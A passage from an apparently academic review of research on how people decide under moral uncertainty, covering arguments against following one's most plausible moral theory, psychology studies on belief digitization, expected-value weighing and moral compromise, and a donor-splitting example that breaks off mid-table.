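The more familiar objection is that the rule ignores stakes. Under the rule, the diner should order the steak despite a 0.4 credence that this is gravely wrong. Defenders can answer that without a common scale, it makes no sense to claim that more is at stake on one view than on the other. This reply doesn't apply to Gustafsson's later argument against the rule, because that argument doesn't rely on comparing one view's values with another's.

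Suppose a person has credence 0.5 in each of two views. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise her credence in that view to 0.6. She will then choose between two options, which Gustafsson calls going up and going down. The choice she faces, and therefore the value of going up, depends on which view the paper favours.

| What she learns | Option | Worth on view 1 | Worth on view 2 |
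|---|---|---|---|
| The paper favours view 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |
| The paper favours view 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |

According to "my favourite theory", she should go up in both cases, because going up is worth 5 and going down is worth 4 on the view she now finds more likely.

Now compare the two plans before she reads the paper, supposing that view 1 is right. The paper is then more likely to favour view 1 than view 2. Her credence in view 1 would be 0.6 if the paper favoured it, the chance that it will is 0.5, and her present credence in view 1 is 0.5. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that the paper favours view 1, given that view 1 is right, is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6. So on view 1 the plans have these expected values:

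- Always going up: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4
- Always going down: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4

The sums are the same if view 2 is right. So she can know in advance that following the rule has a lower expected value than doing the opposite, whichever view is correct. She might get 5, but taking that chance in both cases isn't recommended on either view. If the paper shifts her credence by ε, always going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 if ε is less than 1/4.

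A defender might advise her to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. On each view, the best plan is to go up only if the paper favours that view. Always going up is not the best plan on either view, so she would avoid the problem. But she would have to ignore what she learned about morality from the paper, and Gustafsson sees no reason to give the moment before she read it special authority over her later choices.

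The case is also odd because the options depend on which argument a philosopher has just published. In a more complicated version, a separate random event decides which choice she faces, and the rule still does worse on both views. With the same shift in credence, the rule yields 5.3, while always going down yields 6.

"My favourite option" fails in the same cases, as do several rules that score options by their rank or rescale each view's values to fit the options available. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does not fail, as long as the person keeps the same exchange rate between the views throughout, but Gustafsson thinks this exchange rate is arbitrary. Even if all moral views shared a scale, two versions of utilitarianism could rank everything alike while one treated every difference in value as twice as large as the other did, and no argument for utilitarianism would favour either.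 Gustafsson nevertheless concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best approach available. Theisen notes that philosophers, including some who used to defend it, have largely abandoned the view that one should follow the theory one is most certain of.

People could still behave as the rule describes, because they would notice the loss in Gustafsson's case only if they compared whole plans. Few people do that before an ordinary moral choice.

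### Treating a likely belief as certain

The best psychological reason to expect people to follow only the moral theory they find most plausible comes from research on belief digitization, the habit of treating a probable belief as true when reasoning from it. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) gives the example of a furry animal that is 70 per cent likely to be a rabbit and 30 per cent likely to be a skunk. If 80 per cent of rabbits hop and 2 per cent of skunks do, the chance that the animal will hop is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 57 per cent. Someone who assumes it is a rabbit will answer 80 per cent.

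In their experiments, online participants read about cases such as a lake that had lost two species. One kind of snail could explain both losses, and so could two other kinds together. Participants also read whether bacteria "occasionally" or "usually" spread in lakes with each set of snails, and estimated the chance that bacteria would spread in this lake. If they considered both explanations, their estimates should be higher when bacteria "usually" spread in lakes with the snails from the less likely explanation.

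In the second experiment, participants first estimated how likely each explanation was, giving the simpler one 66 per cent on average and the other 34. The last two experiments had only two kinds of snail, and participants were told the chances of each, about 65 and 35 per cent. The table gives the average estimates, out of 100, of participants who consistently favoured the more likely explanation or, in the later experiments, rated it at least as probable as the other.

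| Experiment | Bacteria "occasional" on both explanations | "Usual" only on the likelier one | "Usual" only on the less likely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants chose an explanation | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| Participants estimated the chance of each explanation | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| Participants read the chance of each explanation | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| Participants also read percentages for "occasionally" and "usually" | 34 | 65 | 48 |

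In the first three experiments, participants' estimates did not rise when the less likely explanation would have made bacteria more common. In the second, participants had just given that explanation a one-in-three chance of being true, so they had not overlooked it. The third is a weaker test, because even the likelier explanation raised estimates by only about 5 points. Participants who gave the less likely explanation its proper weight would have raised their estimates by about 3 points, which is hard to detect.

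The last experiment matters most for moral uncertainty. When participants had all four percentages, the less likely explanation raised their estimates by 14 points, while the correct increase was 21. So people can use a less likely belief when the problem looks like a calculation. Johnson and colleagues suggest that they then treat it as a mathematical exercise instead of relying on their intuitive beliefs. An experiment that stated credences and moral values as numbers could therefore make people look much better at weighing moral views than they are in daily life.

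Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, report the same tendency to rely on the single most likely possibility across eight studies. They attribute it to the difficulty of imagining what would follow in more than one hypothetical world. The tendency may persist when the stakes are higher. Johnson and Hill, in *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, found it again when participants predicted asset prices.

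If people reason about moral views in this way, a diner who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine would choose as though she were certain and order the steak, as "my favourite theory" recommends. But this evidence is more indirect than most, because the participants were unsure about facts and made predictions rather than moral choices.

One finding suggests otherwise. In *Predictions from Uncertain Moral Character*, Johnson, Murphy and colleagues (2019) studied how people predict someone's behaviour from uncertain evidence about that person's character. Participants often allowed for the possibility that the person was bad even when it was fairly unlikely, but showed no sign of doing the same for comparable non-moral traits. They were uncertain about facts, not about which moral view was right. But if unlikely moral dangers attract attention in a way that other unlikely possibilities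 do not, people may also consider a less plausible moral view when it forbids what they are about to do, yet ignore it when it permits the act. "My favourite theory" would not predict this difference.

People seem more inclined to treat moral beliefs as all-or-nothing than scientific ones. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students to classify 20 of their own beliefs about politics, religion, morality and science. For each belief, students chose between saying they believed it was true and saying they believed it was true with some probability. They chose the probability for 8.7 of the 20 on average, and significantly more often for science than for the other three subjects, even after allowing for how likely they thought each belief was. A student who rated a moral claim 80 per cent likely could still find it more natural to call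 it true. This is direct evidence of how people hold moral beliefs, but the students did not choose between acts.

### When one side wins before the choice

A person may also follow a single view because, by the time she chooses, she no longer finds the other one convincing. In what psychologists call a coherence shift, people working towards a decision re-evaluate the considerations on both sides until those favouring one option look strong and the rest look weak. In experiments that Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon published in 1999, participants assessed the arguments in a lawsuit before and after reaching a verdict, and their assessments moved towards the side they had chosen. Simon and Holyoak, with colleagues, later found similar shifts when people chose between job offers, and other researchers have found them in financial auditing.

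These studies mostly concern factual or practical decisions, so they too are indirect evidence about moral uncertainty. In *Moral Coherence Processes*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto see little reason to think that moral judgment works by fundamentally different processes, and they expect it to be highly susceptible to motivated reasoning. Holyoak and Derek Powell have applied the idea to moral decisions, in which they think people revise their values, beliefs and emotions together.

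Coherence shifts and belief digitization can lead to the same choice, but they affect credences differently. In the snail experiments, participants reported a one-in-three chance but then ignored it. After a coherence shift, the reported chance may be lower. Suppose the diner starts with credence 0.4 that eating meat is wrong and assigns the wrong a value of −100. While reading the menu, she thinks that cows probably suffer little and that everybody eats them. By the time she orders, her credence has dropped to 0.05 and the value of the wrong has changed to −5. The steak is now worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.7, so maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends it. A researcher who asked for her credences after the meal would conclude that she had weighed the two views properly, while one who had asked beforehand would conclude that she had ignored a serious possibility.

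### What choices would show that someone follows the rule

There seems to be no published experiment that measures people's credences in rival moral views and then tests whether their choices follow only the one they find most plausible, though one may exist. Such an experiment would have to raise the stakes on the less likely view while keeping the credences fixed. The diner in the earlier example has credence 0.6 that eating meat is fine, and the steak is worth 1 if it is. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she should give up the steak once the possible wrong is worse than −1.5, because 0.4 × 1.5 equals 0.6 × 1. If she follows "my favourite theory", she should order it whether the possible wrong is −1, −10 or −1,000, and change her order only when the other view becomes the more likely one. People often respond to stakes when only the outcomes of a moral choice are uncertain, so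 it would be striking if they ignored them completely here.

Participants' credences would have to be fairly even, and the researcher would have to measure them before and after the choice, in case describing a graver wrong makes people think it less likely.

"My favourite option" also predicts that people will not respond to stakes. A researcher would need at least three views to tell the two rules apart, as in the earlier case where the most likely view forbids killing one person to save ten, but two less likely views together make the killing probably right.

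Some people would not respond to the stakes because they never thought of the second view. A diner who orders steak without thinking about the cow is not following a rule about moral uncertainty, even if she would say, when asked, that there is a 40 per cent chance that eating it is wrong. Asking her before she orders might make her think of the second view, so a researcher could ask only half of the participants about it before they choose. If the question makes people give up the steak, at least some of them had not been thinking about that view. If they keep ordering it however grave the possible wrong, they are either deliberately following their favourite view or treating it as certain without noticing, and their explanations might help to show which.

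## The view that people weigh how likely a moral view is against what it says is at stake

A diner who thinks that eating meat is probably fine might still give up the steak because it would be terrible if she were wrong. She would then be responding both to how likely each moral view is and to how much is at stake on it. Theisen, Germar and Funke (2020), in *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty*, proposed that people's moral judgments follow this pattern in general. According to their hypothesis, one can predict how a person judges an act by multiplying her credence in each moral position by the value the act has on that position, and adding up the products:

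J(a) = c(t₁) × t₁(a) + c(t₂) × t₂(a) + … ,

where J(a) is how good or bad she judges the act a to be.

The right-hand side is the formula for expected choiceworthiness, used here to predict judgments rather than to give advice. The hypothesis could be true even if nobody calculated it consciously, as long as people judged as if they had. It covers only judgments, and someone can judge that she ought not to order the steak and order it anyway. Predicting choices therefore requires also assuming that people do what they judge best.

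### What the hypothesis predicts

The predictions are easiest to see when credence and stakes vary separately. Suppose the steak is worth 1 if eating meat is fine. The table shows the diner's predicted judgment of ordering it, given two credences that eating meat is wrong and two values for how bad ordering it would be if so.

| Credence that eating meat is wrong | The wrong is worth −10 | The wrong is worth −100 |
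|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −9.1 |
| 0.4 | −3.4 | −39.4 |

Her judgment of the steak should fall along each row and down each column. More distinctively, the stakes should matter more to her when her credence is higher. Changing the wrong from −10 to −100 lowers her judgment by 9 points at a credence of 0.1 and by 36 points at a credence of 0.4. If she instead subtracted separate amounts for how likely the wrong was and how grave it was, the drop would be the same in both rows. If she followed "my favourite theory", she would judge the steak to be worth 1 in all four cases. If she went by the worst case, her judgment would depend only on the column.

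The hypothesis also implies that high stakes can make up for a low credence. A credence of 0.001 in a view on which the steak is worth −100,000 should lower her judgment by about 100 points. It would be surprising if such unlikely views generally determined people's judgments, so the hypothesis is more plausible for views that a person takes seriously.

### Whether moral confidence behaves like probability

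The weights in the formula are probabilities, so the hypothesis holds only if people's confidence in moral claims behaves at least roughly like probability. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* (2024). They start from the philosopher Michael Smith's distinction between the certitude of a moral judgment, which corresponds to credence, and its importance, which corresponds to choiceworthiness. Someone can be equally sure that murder and lying to a friend for gain are wrong, and still think murder far worse.

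Cohen and colleagues tested one property of probabilities, finite additivity. This means that if two things cannot both be true, the probability that either is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Someone who is certain that the hot drink on its way is either tea or coffee, and 70 per cent sure that it is tea, should be 30 per cent sure that it is coffee. Desires do not have to add up like this, since she might want both drinks very much.

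In the first study, 389 members of an Israeli online panel considered dilemmas such as whether to travel to India or South America. Each participant rated only one side of any dilemma. Some moved a slider between "not at all" and "very much" to show how strongly they believed they would go to India, and others did the same for South America. For other dilemmas, participants rated how much they wanted one of the outcomes. Cohen and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far the averages for the two sides were from adding up to 100. Belief ratings came significantly closer to that total than desire ratings did, whether or not participants thought the dilemma was important.

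The second study, with 355 participants, added moral judgments. In one dilemma, refugees from Africa want to enter the participant's country, and participants rated how appropriate it would be to let them in or to send them back. The sums missed 100 by an average of 7.0 points for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgments and 16.6 for desires. Moral judgments differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. A model in which moral judgments resemble beliefs predicted the data about 9.6 times better than one in which they resemble desires. But a direct test of whether moral judgments and beliefs were alike was inconclusive, and each type of rating came from a different set of dilemmas.

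The averages could also add up to 100 even if no individual's ratings do. Suppose half the population would rate both letting the refugees in and sending them back at 80, perhaps because they think a country may do either, and the other half would rate both at 20. Each option would then average 50, so the averages would add up to 100, but each person's own ratings would add up to 160 or 40. Ruling this out would require the same people to rate both options, perhaps some days apart so that they didn't just make the second answer match the first.

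Moral ratings may not need to add up to 100. A person cannot spend the same trip in both India and South America, but admitting the refugees and turning them away could both be appropriate for a country. Someone could then be confident that each is appropriate without violating the laws of probability.

The wording of the question raises a more serious problem for the expected-value hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues asked participants to what extent they considered an act appropriate, and argue that the Hebrew word they used has a clearly moral sense. But a participant might put the slider in the middle because she is unsure whether the act is right, or because she is sure that it is only moderately right. The ratings may mix certitude with importance, which Cohen and colleagues set out to distinguish. They are also weak as direct evidence about moral uncertainty because nobody asked whether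 participants' doubts were about values or about facts, such as what would happen to the refugees if they were sent back.

In the third study, the most relevant to stakes, Cohen and colleagues gave the same 21 moral dilemmas to three groups, 717 people in all. One group rated their beliefs, another their desires and the third their moral judgments. Desire ratings came closer to adding up to 100 than in the non-moral dilemmas of the earlier studies. The more appropriate the moral judgment group thought an outcome was on average, the more the desire group wanted it. Cohen and colleagues take this to support the idea that, in moral matters, people want something roughly to the extent that they believe it is right.

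The idea that desire follows only confidence that an act is permissible differs from the expected-value hypothesis because it leaves out how much is at stake. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks eating meat is equally likely to be permissible, with a value of 10, or impermissible, with a value of −100. Its expected value is 10 × 0.5 + (−100) × 0.5 = −45, so she should be strongly against it. If her desire followed only her confidence that eating meat was permissible, it would be halfway up the scale. The two ideas agree only if every permissible act has a value of 1 and every impermissible act a value of 0. People surely think that some wrongs are worse than others, and Cohen and colleagues call their result surprising for that reason. Because the study did not vary the stakes, it is weak evidence against the expected-value hypothesis, but it does not support the claim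 that people multiply confidence by stakes.

### A test without published results

Theisen and colleagues planned a more direct test in 2020, an online experiment with 200 undergraduates. They wanted to compare how factual uncertainty affects a purely consequentialist evaluation, which considers only an act's results, with how moral uncertainty affects participants' own evaluation, which might also take moral rules into account. If the same kind of formula had fitted both, the many studies of uncertain outcomes would have become more informative about moral uncertainty.

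The three researchers do not appear to have published the results. In one sentence of their plan for a follow-up study, *Taking moral uncertainty into account* (2021), they report that the first study indicated that participants' evaluations of an act depended on an interaction between how likely they thought consequentialism was to be right and how morally uncertain they were. The follow-up was meant to replicate this with four sacrificial dilemmas, a standard questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes, and eleven statements measuring participants' uncertainty. Its results do not seem to have been published either, and Theisen's dissertation, submitted in 2024, contains neither study.

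Even if the interaction between credence and uncertainty is real, the hypothesis predicts a different one, between credence and stakes. Participants who felt very unsure may have stayed near the middle of the rating scale whatever they thought of consequentialism. That would weaken the link between their credence and their evaluations, producing an interaction with uncertainty even if no one multiplied credences by values. It is hard to say more because the plan gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect.

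### Multiplying lives by probabilities

The evidence that people combine likelihood with value is better when only the outcomes of a moral choice are uncertain. In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms* (2010), Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene scanned the brains of 34 people as they judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. They varied the size of the group and the probability that its members would die if nobody acted. The expected loss is the same for twenty people with a 50 per cent chance of dying as for ten who are certain to die.

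Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum tracked the expected number of lives. Both brain regions also respond to expected value when people choose between amounts of money. In the Harvard Gazette's *What's right for me* (2010), Shenhav suggested that life-and-death decisions depend on brain structures that first evolved for simpler choices, such as how to get food.

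Research on brain damage fits the idea that moral and financial choices share some brain mechanisms. A later meta-analysis, *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, cites studies in which patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more willing to accept harmful sacrifices, and others in which they gambled badly. But a region can contribute to both kinds of choice without doing the same calculation in each.

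These findings are indirect evidence about moral uncertainty. The participants in the scanner knew the probability that the group would die, but nobody measured how likely they thought it was that sacrificing a life could be right. If the brain can multiply a probability by a number of lives, perhaps it can also multiply a credence in a moral view by what is at stake on that view. However, nobody gives participants a number for that credence, and they may never have thought about it.

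The values in the hypothesis can also differ from person to person, unlike expected deaths. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, a later brain-imaging study, objects that the expected number of deaths is the same for every participant, so brain activity that tracks it cannot explain why people value the options differently. Two participants might agree that ten lives are at stake, while one thinks this easily justifies a killing and the other thinks it barely counts.

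Later experiments suggest that people respond to expected lives but do not simply multiply the number of lives by the probability. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 1,019 online participants to rate plans from −5 (very confident that the person should not carry out the plan) to 5 (very confident that he should). In half of the scenarios, the plan would certainly save two people but raise the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. The expected number of extra deaths among the bystanders was always one, so anyone who judged by expected lives would give the same rating whatever the starting risk.

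| Change in the bystanders' risk of death | Average rating |
|---|---|
| From 0% to 25% | 1.55 |
| From 25% to 50% | 1.19 |
| From 50% to 75% | 0.89 |
| From 75% to 100% | −0.55 |

Participants mostly supported the plan until it made the bystanders' deaths certain. In the other scenarios, the plan would certainly kill one bystander and lower the risk to a group of eight by 25 percentage points. Participants' ratings in these scenarios did not depend reliably on the group's initial risk. On average, participants favoured plans expected to save twice as many lives as they took, as the expected-value account predicts, but that account cannot explain the drop in the last row.

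If people treat credences the way they treat these risks, the diner might react much more strongly when an argument raises her credence that eating meat is gravely wrong from 0.75 to 1 than when it raises it from 0.25 to 0.5. Under the expected-value hypothesis, equal increases should always have the same effect. No one seems to have looked for such distortions of probability in credences about moral views.

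### Weights that combine certainty and importance

Psychologists who study sacrificial dilemmas already estimate how much weight people give to consequences and to moral rules. These estimates were designed to solve a different problem, although the consequences and the rules could stand for two moral views in a test of the hypothesis.

In the best-known dilemmas, a participant who would kill one person to save five might care a great deal about the five or very little about the killing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give the example of people with many psychopathic traits, who approve of such killings more often than others do, probably because they mind causing harm less and not because they care more about everyone's welfare. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used a method called process dissociation to separate the two explanations. They added cases in which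 breaking the moral rule would not produce the better outcome, then used the answers to both kinds of case to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences and to rules separately.

The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, also separates both sensitivities from a general preference for doing nothing. Participants judge four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director could stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a medicine that would kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and only causes severe stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine for treatment at home, which might spread either the deadly virus or the milder one. A rule against killing counts against acting in the first pair, while a duty to save the student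 counts in favor of acting in the second.

The model has three parameters between 0 and 1. With probability C, a person gives the answer with the better consequences. If she does not, she follows the moral rule with probability N. If she does neither, she prefers inaction with probability I. The probability that she would give the student the fatal medicine is therefore

- C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) if the virus is deadly to others
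- (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) if it only causes cramps

The difference between the two is C. If someone approves of such acts in 50 per cent of cases where they do more good than harm, and in 20 per cent of cases where they do not, her C is 0.3.

C measures how often the consequences change her answer, whatever the reason, so her score of 0.3 does not show that she has a credence of 0.3 in the view that only consequences matter. She might be quite certain that consequences matter but think that they only occasionally outweigh a rule. Theisen's complaint about mixing importance with certainty applies to process dissociation as well as to the CNI model. Gawronski and Ng report that people's C scores were fairly stable over a month, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two tests. This does not help to separate certainty from importance, because a person can stay unsure about the same moral question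 for a month.

The three-option example shows that people with very different moral beliefs can make the same choice. Ruth has the credences and values from the original table. Ben is more confident than Ruth in view 1, but thinks that more is at stake if view 2 is right. Carla is certain of a single view that takes several considerations into account.

| Person | View and credence | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C |
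|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | View 1 (0.6) | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| | View 2 (0.4) | −10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ben | View 1 (0.8) | 7.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| | View 2 (0.2) | −20 | 16 | 10 |
| Carla | Her own view (1) | 2 | 5.6 | 5 |

For Ben, option B comes to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 16 = 5.6, as it does for Ruth. All three people have totals of 2 for A, 5.6 for B and 5 for C. If the expected-value hypothesis is true, they will all choose B, and their ratings will match if a researcher asks how good each option is.

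Raising the stakes may not distinguish them either. Theisen notes that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas change with the number of lives at stake, including in experiments by Guzmán and colleagues that offer intermediate options. But Carla could respond to the number of lives because her own view gives weight to lives. And Ben's credence in view 2 is half of Ruth's, so if a life is worth twice as much on his version of that view as on hers, saving one more life adds the same amount to both their totals.

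A researcher could try to tell Ruth, Ben and Carla apart by asking how certain they are about the relative importance of competing moral considerations. Theisen thinks it might be possible to ask this without assuming moral facts. The researcher could also give them a good argument. Suppose Ruth reads a defence of view 1 that raises her credence in it from 0.6 to 0.8, without changing what she thinks is at stake on either view. Option A is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 to her and option B is worth 4.8, so she should switch to A. Ben, whose credence in view 1 is already 0.8, should still choose B.

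## The view that people compromise between moral views

Someone with moral doubts about eating meat could give it up only on weekdays, which would partly satisfy both of the moral views she takes seriously. The dilemmas psychologists usually use don't allow such compromises. For example, participants can only push a man in front of a trolley or leave him where he is. When researchers have offered options in between, many people have chosen them.

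### A war with options in between

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it was certain to win. In one version, conventional fighting would kill six million soldiers and almost no civilians. Bombing the enemy's population would kill four million civilians but end the war at once, saving almost all the soldiers. The country could also bomb less, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants gave the answer they felt was morally right.

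Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers under each of two descriptions of the people at risk. In one, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. Fifteen of the 21 versions had at least one option between the extremes.

71 per cent of participants chose a middle option under at least one description. Of the people who compromised, 85 per cent did so three or more times, so few of these choices can have been mistakes. They took a middle option 58 per cent of the time when one was available.

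Participants also responded to the numbers. The more soldiers the country could save for each civilian it killed, the larger the share of soldiers they wanted to save. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. With a little rounding, it values an outcome at

√(α × c) + √((1 − α) × s),

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. The weight was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. At a weight of 0.61, the best outcome by this formula saves about 49 per cent of the soldiers if each civilian killed saves 1.5 of them, 66 per cent if each saves three, and 82 per cent if each saves seven.

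Nobody asked participants whether they had doubts about values, so this is weak direct evidence about moral uncertainty, like most evidence from sacrificial dilemmas.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness does not easily explain the middle choices. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in a view on which every life is worth 1, and 0.5 in a view on which sparing a civilian is worth 3 and saving a soldier is worth nothing. Sparing a civilian then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and saving a soldier has an expected value of 0.5. She should choose the heaviest bombing if each civilian death saves more than four soldiers, and no bombing if each saves fewer. Like option C in the three-option example, each middle option is worth the same on either view as a lottery between the extremes, so it can't be better than both.

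A middle option can be best if sparing the first million civilians matters more than sparing the fourth million, as the square roots in the formula imply. Someone might believe this because she thinks it especially bad for one group to bear the whole loss. That belief would be part of a moral view, and she could hold it without any doubt about which moral view is right.

### Consistent compromises

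Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each participant's answers were consistent, using the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a standard from economics. Roughly, a participant passes if a single ranking of outcomes, in which saving more lives is always better, could explain all their choices.

Two versions from the study show how someone could fail. In the first, she can save two million civilians and no soldiers, one million civilians and three million soldiers, or no civilians and seven million soldiers. She chooses the middle option. In the second, her options include saving one million civilians and four million soldiers, or no civilians and six million soldiers. She saves the six million soldiers.

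No ranking allows both of her choices. The first implies that one million civilians and three million soldiers are worth at least as much as seven million soldiers, and therefore more than six million. The second implies that six million soldiers are worth at least as much as one million civilians and four million soldiers, and therefore more than one million civilians and three million soldiers.

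A set of 21 answers could contain up to 152 such contradictions. The table gives the results for the description in which neither group had wanted the war.

| Group | Made no contradictions | Median number of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose a middle option at least once | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated people answering at random | about 0% | 61 |
| Simulated people responding to the numbers as participants did on average | about 0% | 45 |
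| Simulated people who are consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 1 |

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a "moral trade-off system", which weighs conflicting values and picks the available option that feels most right. They think it must work without conscious reasoning, because a participant who tried to stay consistent deliberately would have to track up to 435 comparisons between outcomes.

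They also argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, but always going halfway between the extremes seems to be a rule that could. The halfway point is where c × s is greatest, so a person who always chose it would answer as though she ranked outcomes by that product. She might occasionally contradict herself in the study, because it rounded the options to whole millions and sometimes offered no middle one. The average answers changed with the numbers, so participants can't all have gone halfway every time, but a person can still be consistent without having weighed anything.

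The study started a dispute with Joshua Greene, whose dual-process theory traces moral dilemmas to a conflict between an emotional reaction against harming people and a deliberate calculation of costs and benefits. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that such dilemmas feel impossible to resolve because people cannot trade off what one process requires against what the other requires. Guzmán and colleagues took this to imply that people would never compromise.

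Greene replied in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023) that the theory does not rule out compromise judgments. According to *Reply to Greene*, by Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), he also argued that the theory allows for responses to changing numbers, and cited earlier work in which emotion and calculation combine into one judgment. Cosmides and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the war study, answer that this earlier work concerned only extreme options and contains no mechanism that would make compromises consistent. In another commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene wrote that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

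Both sides now accept that people compromise, but they disagree about the mental process behind it. Neither account treats how sure a person is of a moral view as a separate factor, so resolving the dispute would not show whether the people who compromised were unsure which view was right.

### Adding and multiplying

A compromise between two moral views resembles a compromise between two groups of people who want different things. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) studied compromise between groups in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They told American participants about health policies that would affect three groups differently, and asked which of three proposals was the best compromise.

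They compared two formulas. The first multiplies each group's benefit by the group's size and adds the results. It has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, with groups in place of views and sizes in place of credences. The second, the Nash product, raises each benefit to the power of the group's size and multiplies the results, much like the bargaining formula in the first section. The two can rank options differently, as in this case, where the benefits are dollars off the average medical visit. The table omits group sizes because they are equal and so don't affect the ranking.

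| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Even | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The uneven proposal saves more money in total but has the lower product, because multiplying by 1 does not increase the product.

Some participants also saw charts, one showing each proposal's sum as an area and another showing its product as the volume of a box. The first two columns below cover cases where the formulas disagreed, and the last covers cases where they agreed. Guessing would give 33 per cent in every column.

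| Charts | Chose the option with the highest product | Chose the option with the highest sum | Chose the option that was highest on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Participants clearly preferred the product to the sum, even when a chart made the sum easy to see. Without charts, many apparently struggled with the numbers, since only 42 per cent chose the best option when it was the same under both formulas.

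A preference for equality could explain part of this. Moore and colleagues therefore tested a third formula, which subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. Whenever this formula and the product gave different answers, participants preferred the option with the higher product, whatever the size of the penalty. They also preferred that option to the one that was best for the worst-off group.

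Moore and colleagues doubt that anyone was doing the multiplication in their head. *Resource rational contractualism* offers one possible explanation, which is that people use mental shortcuts to approximate what everyone would agree to if they could negotiate. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes experiments by Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues that fit this idea. Participants considered a case in which a stranger offers someone a large sum to repaint a neighbour's house without permission. Many found it acceptable to take the money if it was enough to compensate the neighbour, and more so if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably agree.

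Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler set of problems, when one option was best on both formulas, it chose that option more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. With more varied numbers, it did so in every condition. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models did worse. All of these models are several generations old.

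The participants were not unsure about values or facts, so the study bears on moral uncertainty only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on fairness. If one group saves one dollar while the others save 101, its members could reasonably complain. But a diner who orders steak doesn't treat anyone unfairly just by neglecting the view that eating meat is wrong. Someone might therefore insist on an even deal between groups of people but see no need for one between her own moral beliefs.

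### A donor with two moral views

Some philosophers think moral views should get something like a fair share. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor, Jane, torn between paying for deworming pills for distant children and supporting soup kitchens in her own town. They find it intuitive that she should divide her money in proportion to her credences, so that if she has credence 0.6 in the view that favours deworming, 60 per cent of the money goes to deworming.

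To compare this with other rules, suppose that Jane has $100. On view 1, a dollar is worth 5 if it goes to deworming and 1 if it goes to soup kitchens. On view 2, the values are reversed. If she gives d dollars to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the donation is worth

- 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on view 1
- d + 5 × (100 − d) = 500 − 4d on view 2

If she gives d dollars to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This rises with every dollar, so she should give all $100 to deworming. The total is then 340, compared with 308 for a 60/40 split.

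Bargaining rules usually split the money, but the amounts depend on what happens if the two sides fail to agree. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' version, an imaginary representative of each view owns a share of the money equal to Jane's credence in that view, and can spend it without the other's consent. Neither can gain from a deal in this case, so the money is split 60/40. The formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss gives the same split if failing to agree would give each side its worst possible result. If Jane would instead donate nothing, the formula gives 65/35.

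The last column of the table shows what happens if everything on view 2 becomes twice as important.

| Rule | Dollars to deworming | If the stakes on view 2 double |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 60 | 60 |
| Bargaining, fallback is a proportional split | 60 | 60 |
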